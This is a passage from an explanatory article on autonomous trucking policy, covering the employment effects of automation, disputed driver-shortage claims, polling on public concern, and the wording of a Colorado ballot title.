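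The effect of automation on drivers' jobs depends as much on its speed as on its extent. Long-haul companies lose a large part of their workforce every year because the pay is modest for the hours and drivers are away from home for weeks. A 2021 study for the US Department of Transportation found that this turnover would absorb the change without layoffs unless adoption was fast. Fong's office cites a shortage of 80,000 drivers in 2021, which it expects to double by 2030, but many drivers dispute that there is a shortage and blame poor pay for the unfilled jobs. Automation could also eliminate jobs that people who left trucking voluntarily might have returned to. Pennsylvania's House has ordered a study of job losses in trucking and related work, with input from licensed drivers and unions, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* Like Newsom's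 2023 instruction, the order treats employment as an issue in its own right.

### What the polls asked

In a March 2026 poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of insurers and consumer groups that campaigns for stricter vehicle rules, 85% of respondents said they were concerned about sharing the road with autonomous trucks. "Concerned" covers anything from mild unease to terror, and many people are uneasy beside an 80,000-pound truck with a human driver. The figure would be more informative alongside responses about ordinary trucks.

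In a 2025 survey by the motoring club AAA, about six in ten American drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one. Neither result shows how many people would support a law requiring a driver, or how many would still support it if it raised delivery prices.

Colorado's ballot would have put the legal question directly, but its wording might have affected the result. The ballot title in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) begins by asking whether to "prohibit the use of an automated driving system on a highway" to drive heavy commercial vehicles. Some voters who would happily require a trained driver might hesitate to prohibit a technology. The campaign would have had until 3 November to explain that the two were nearly the same.
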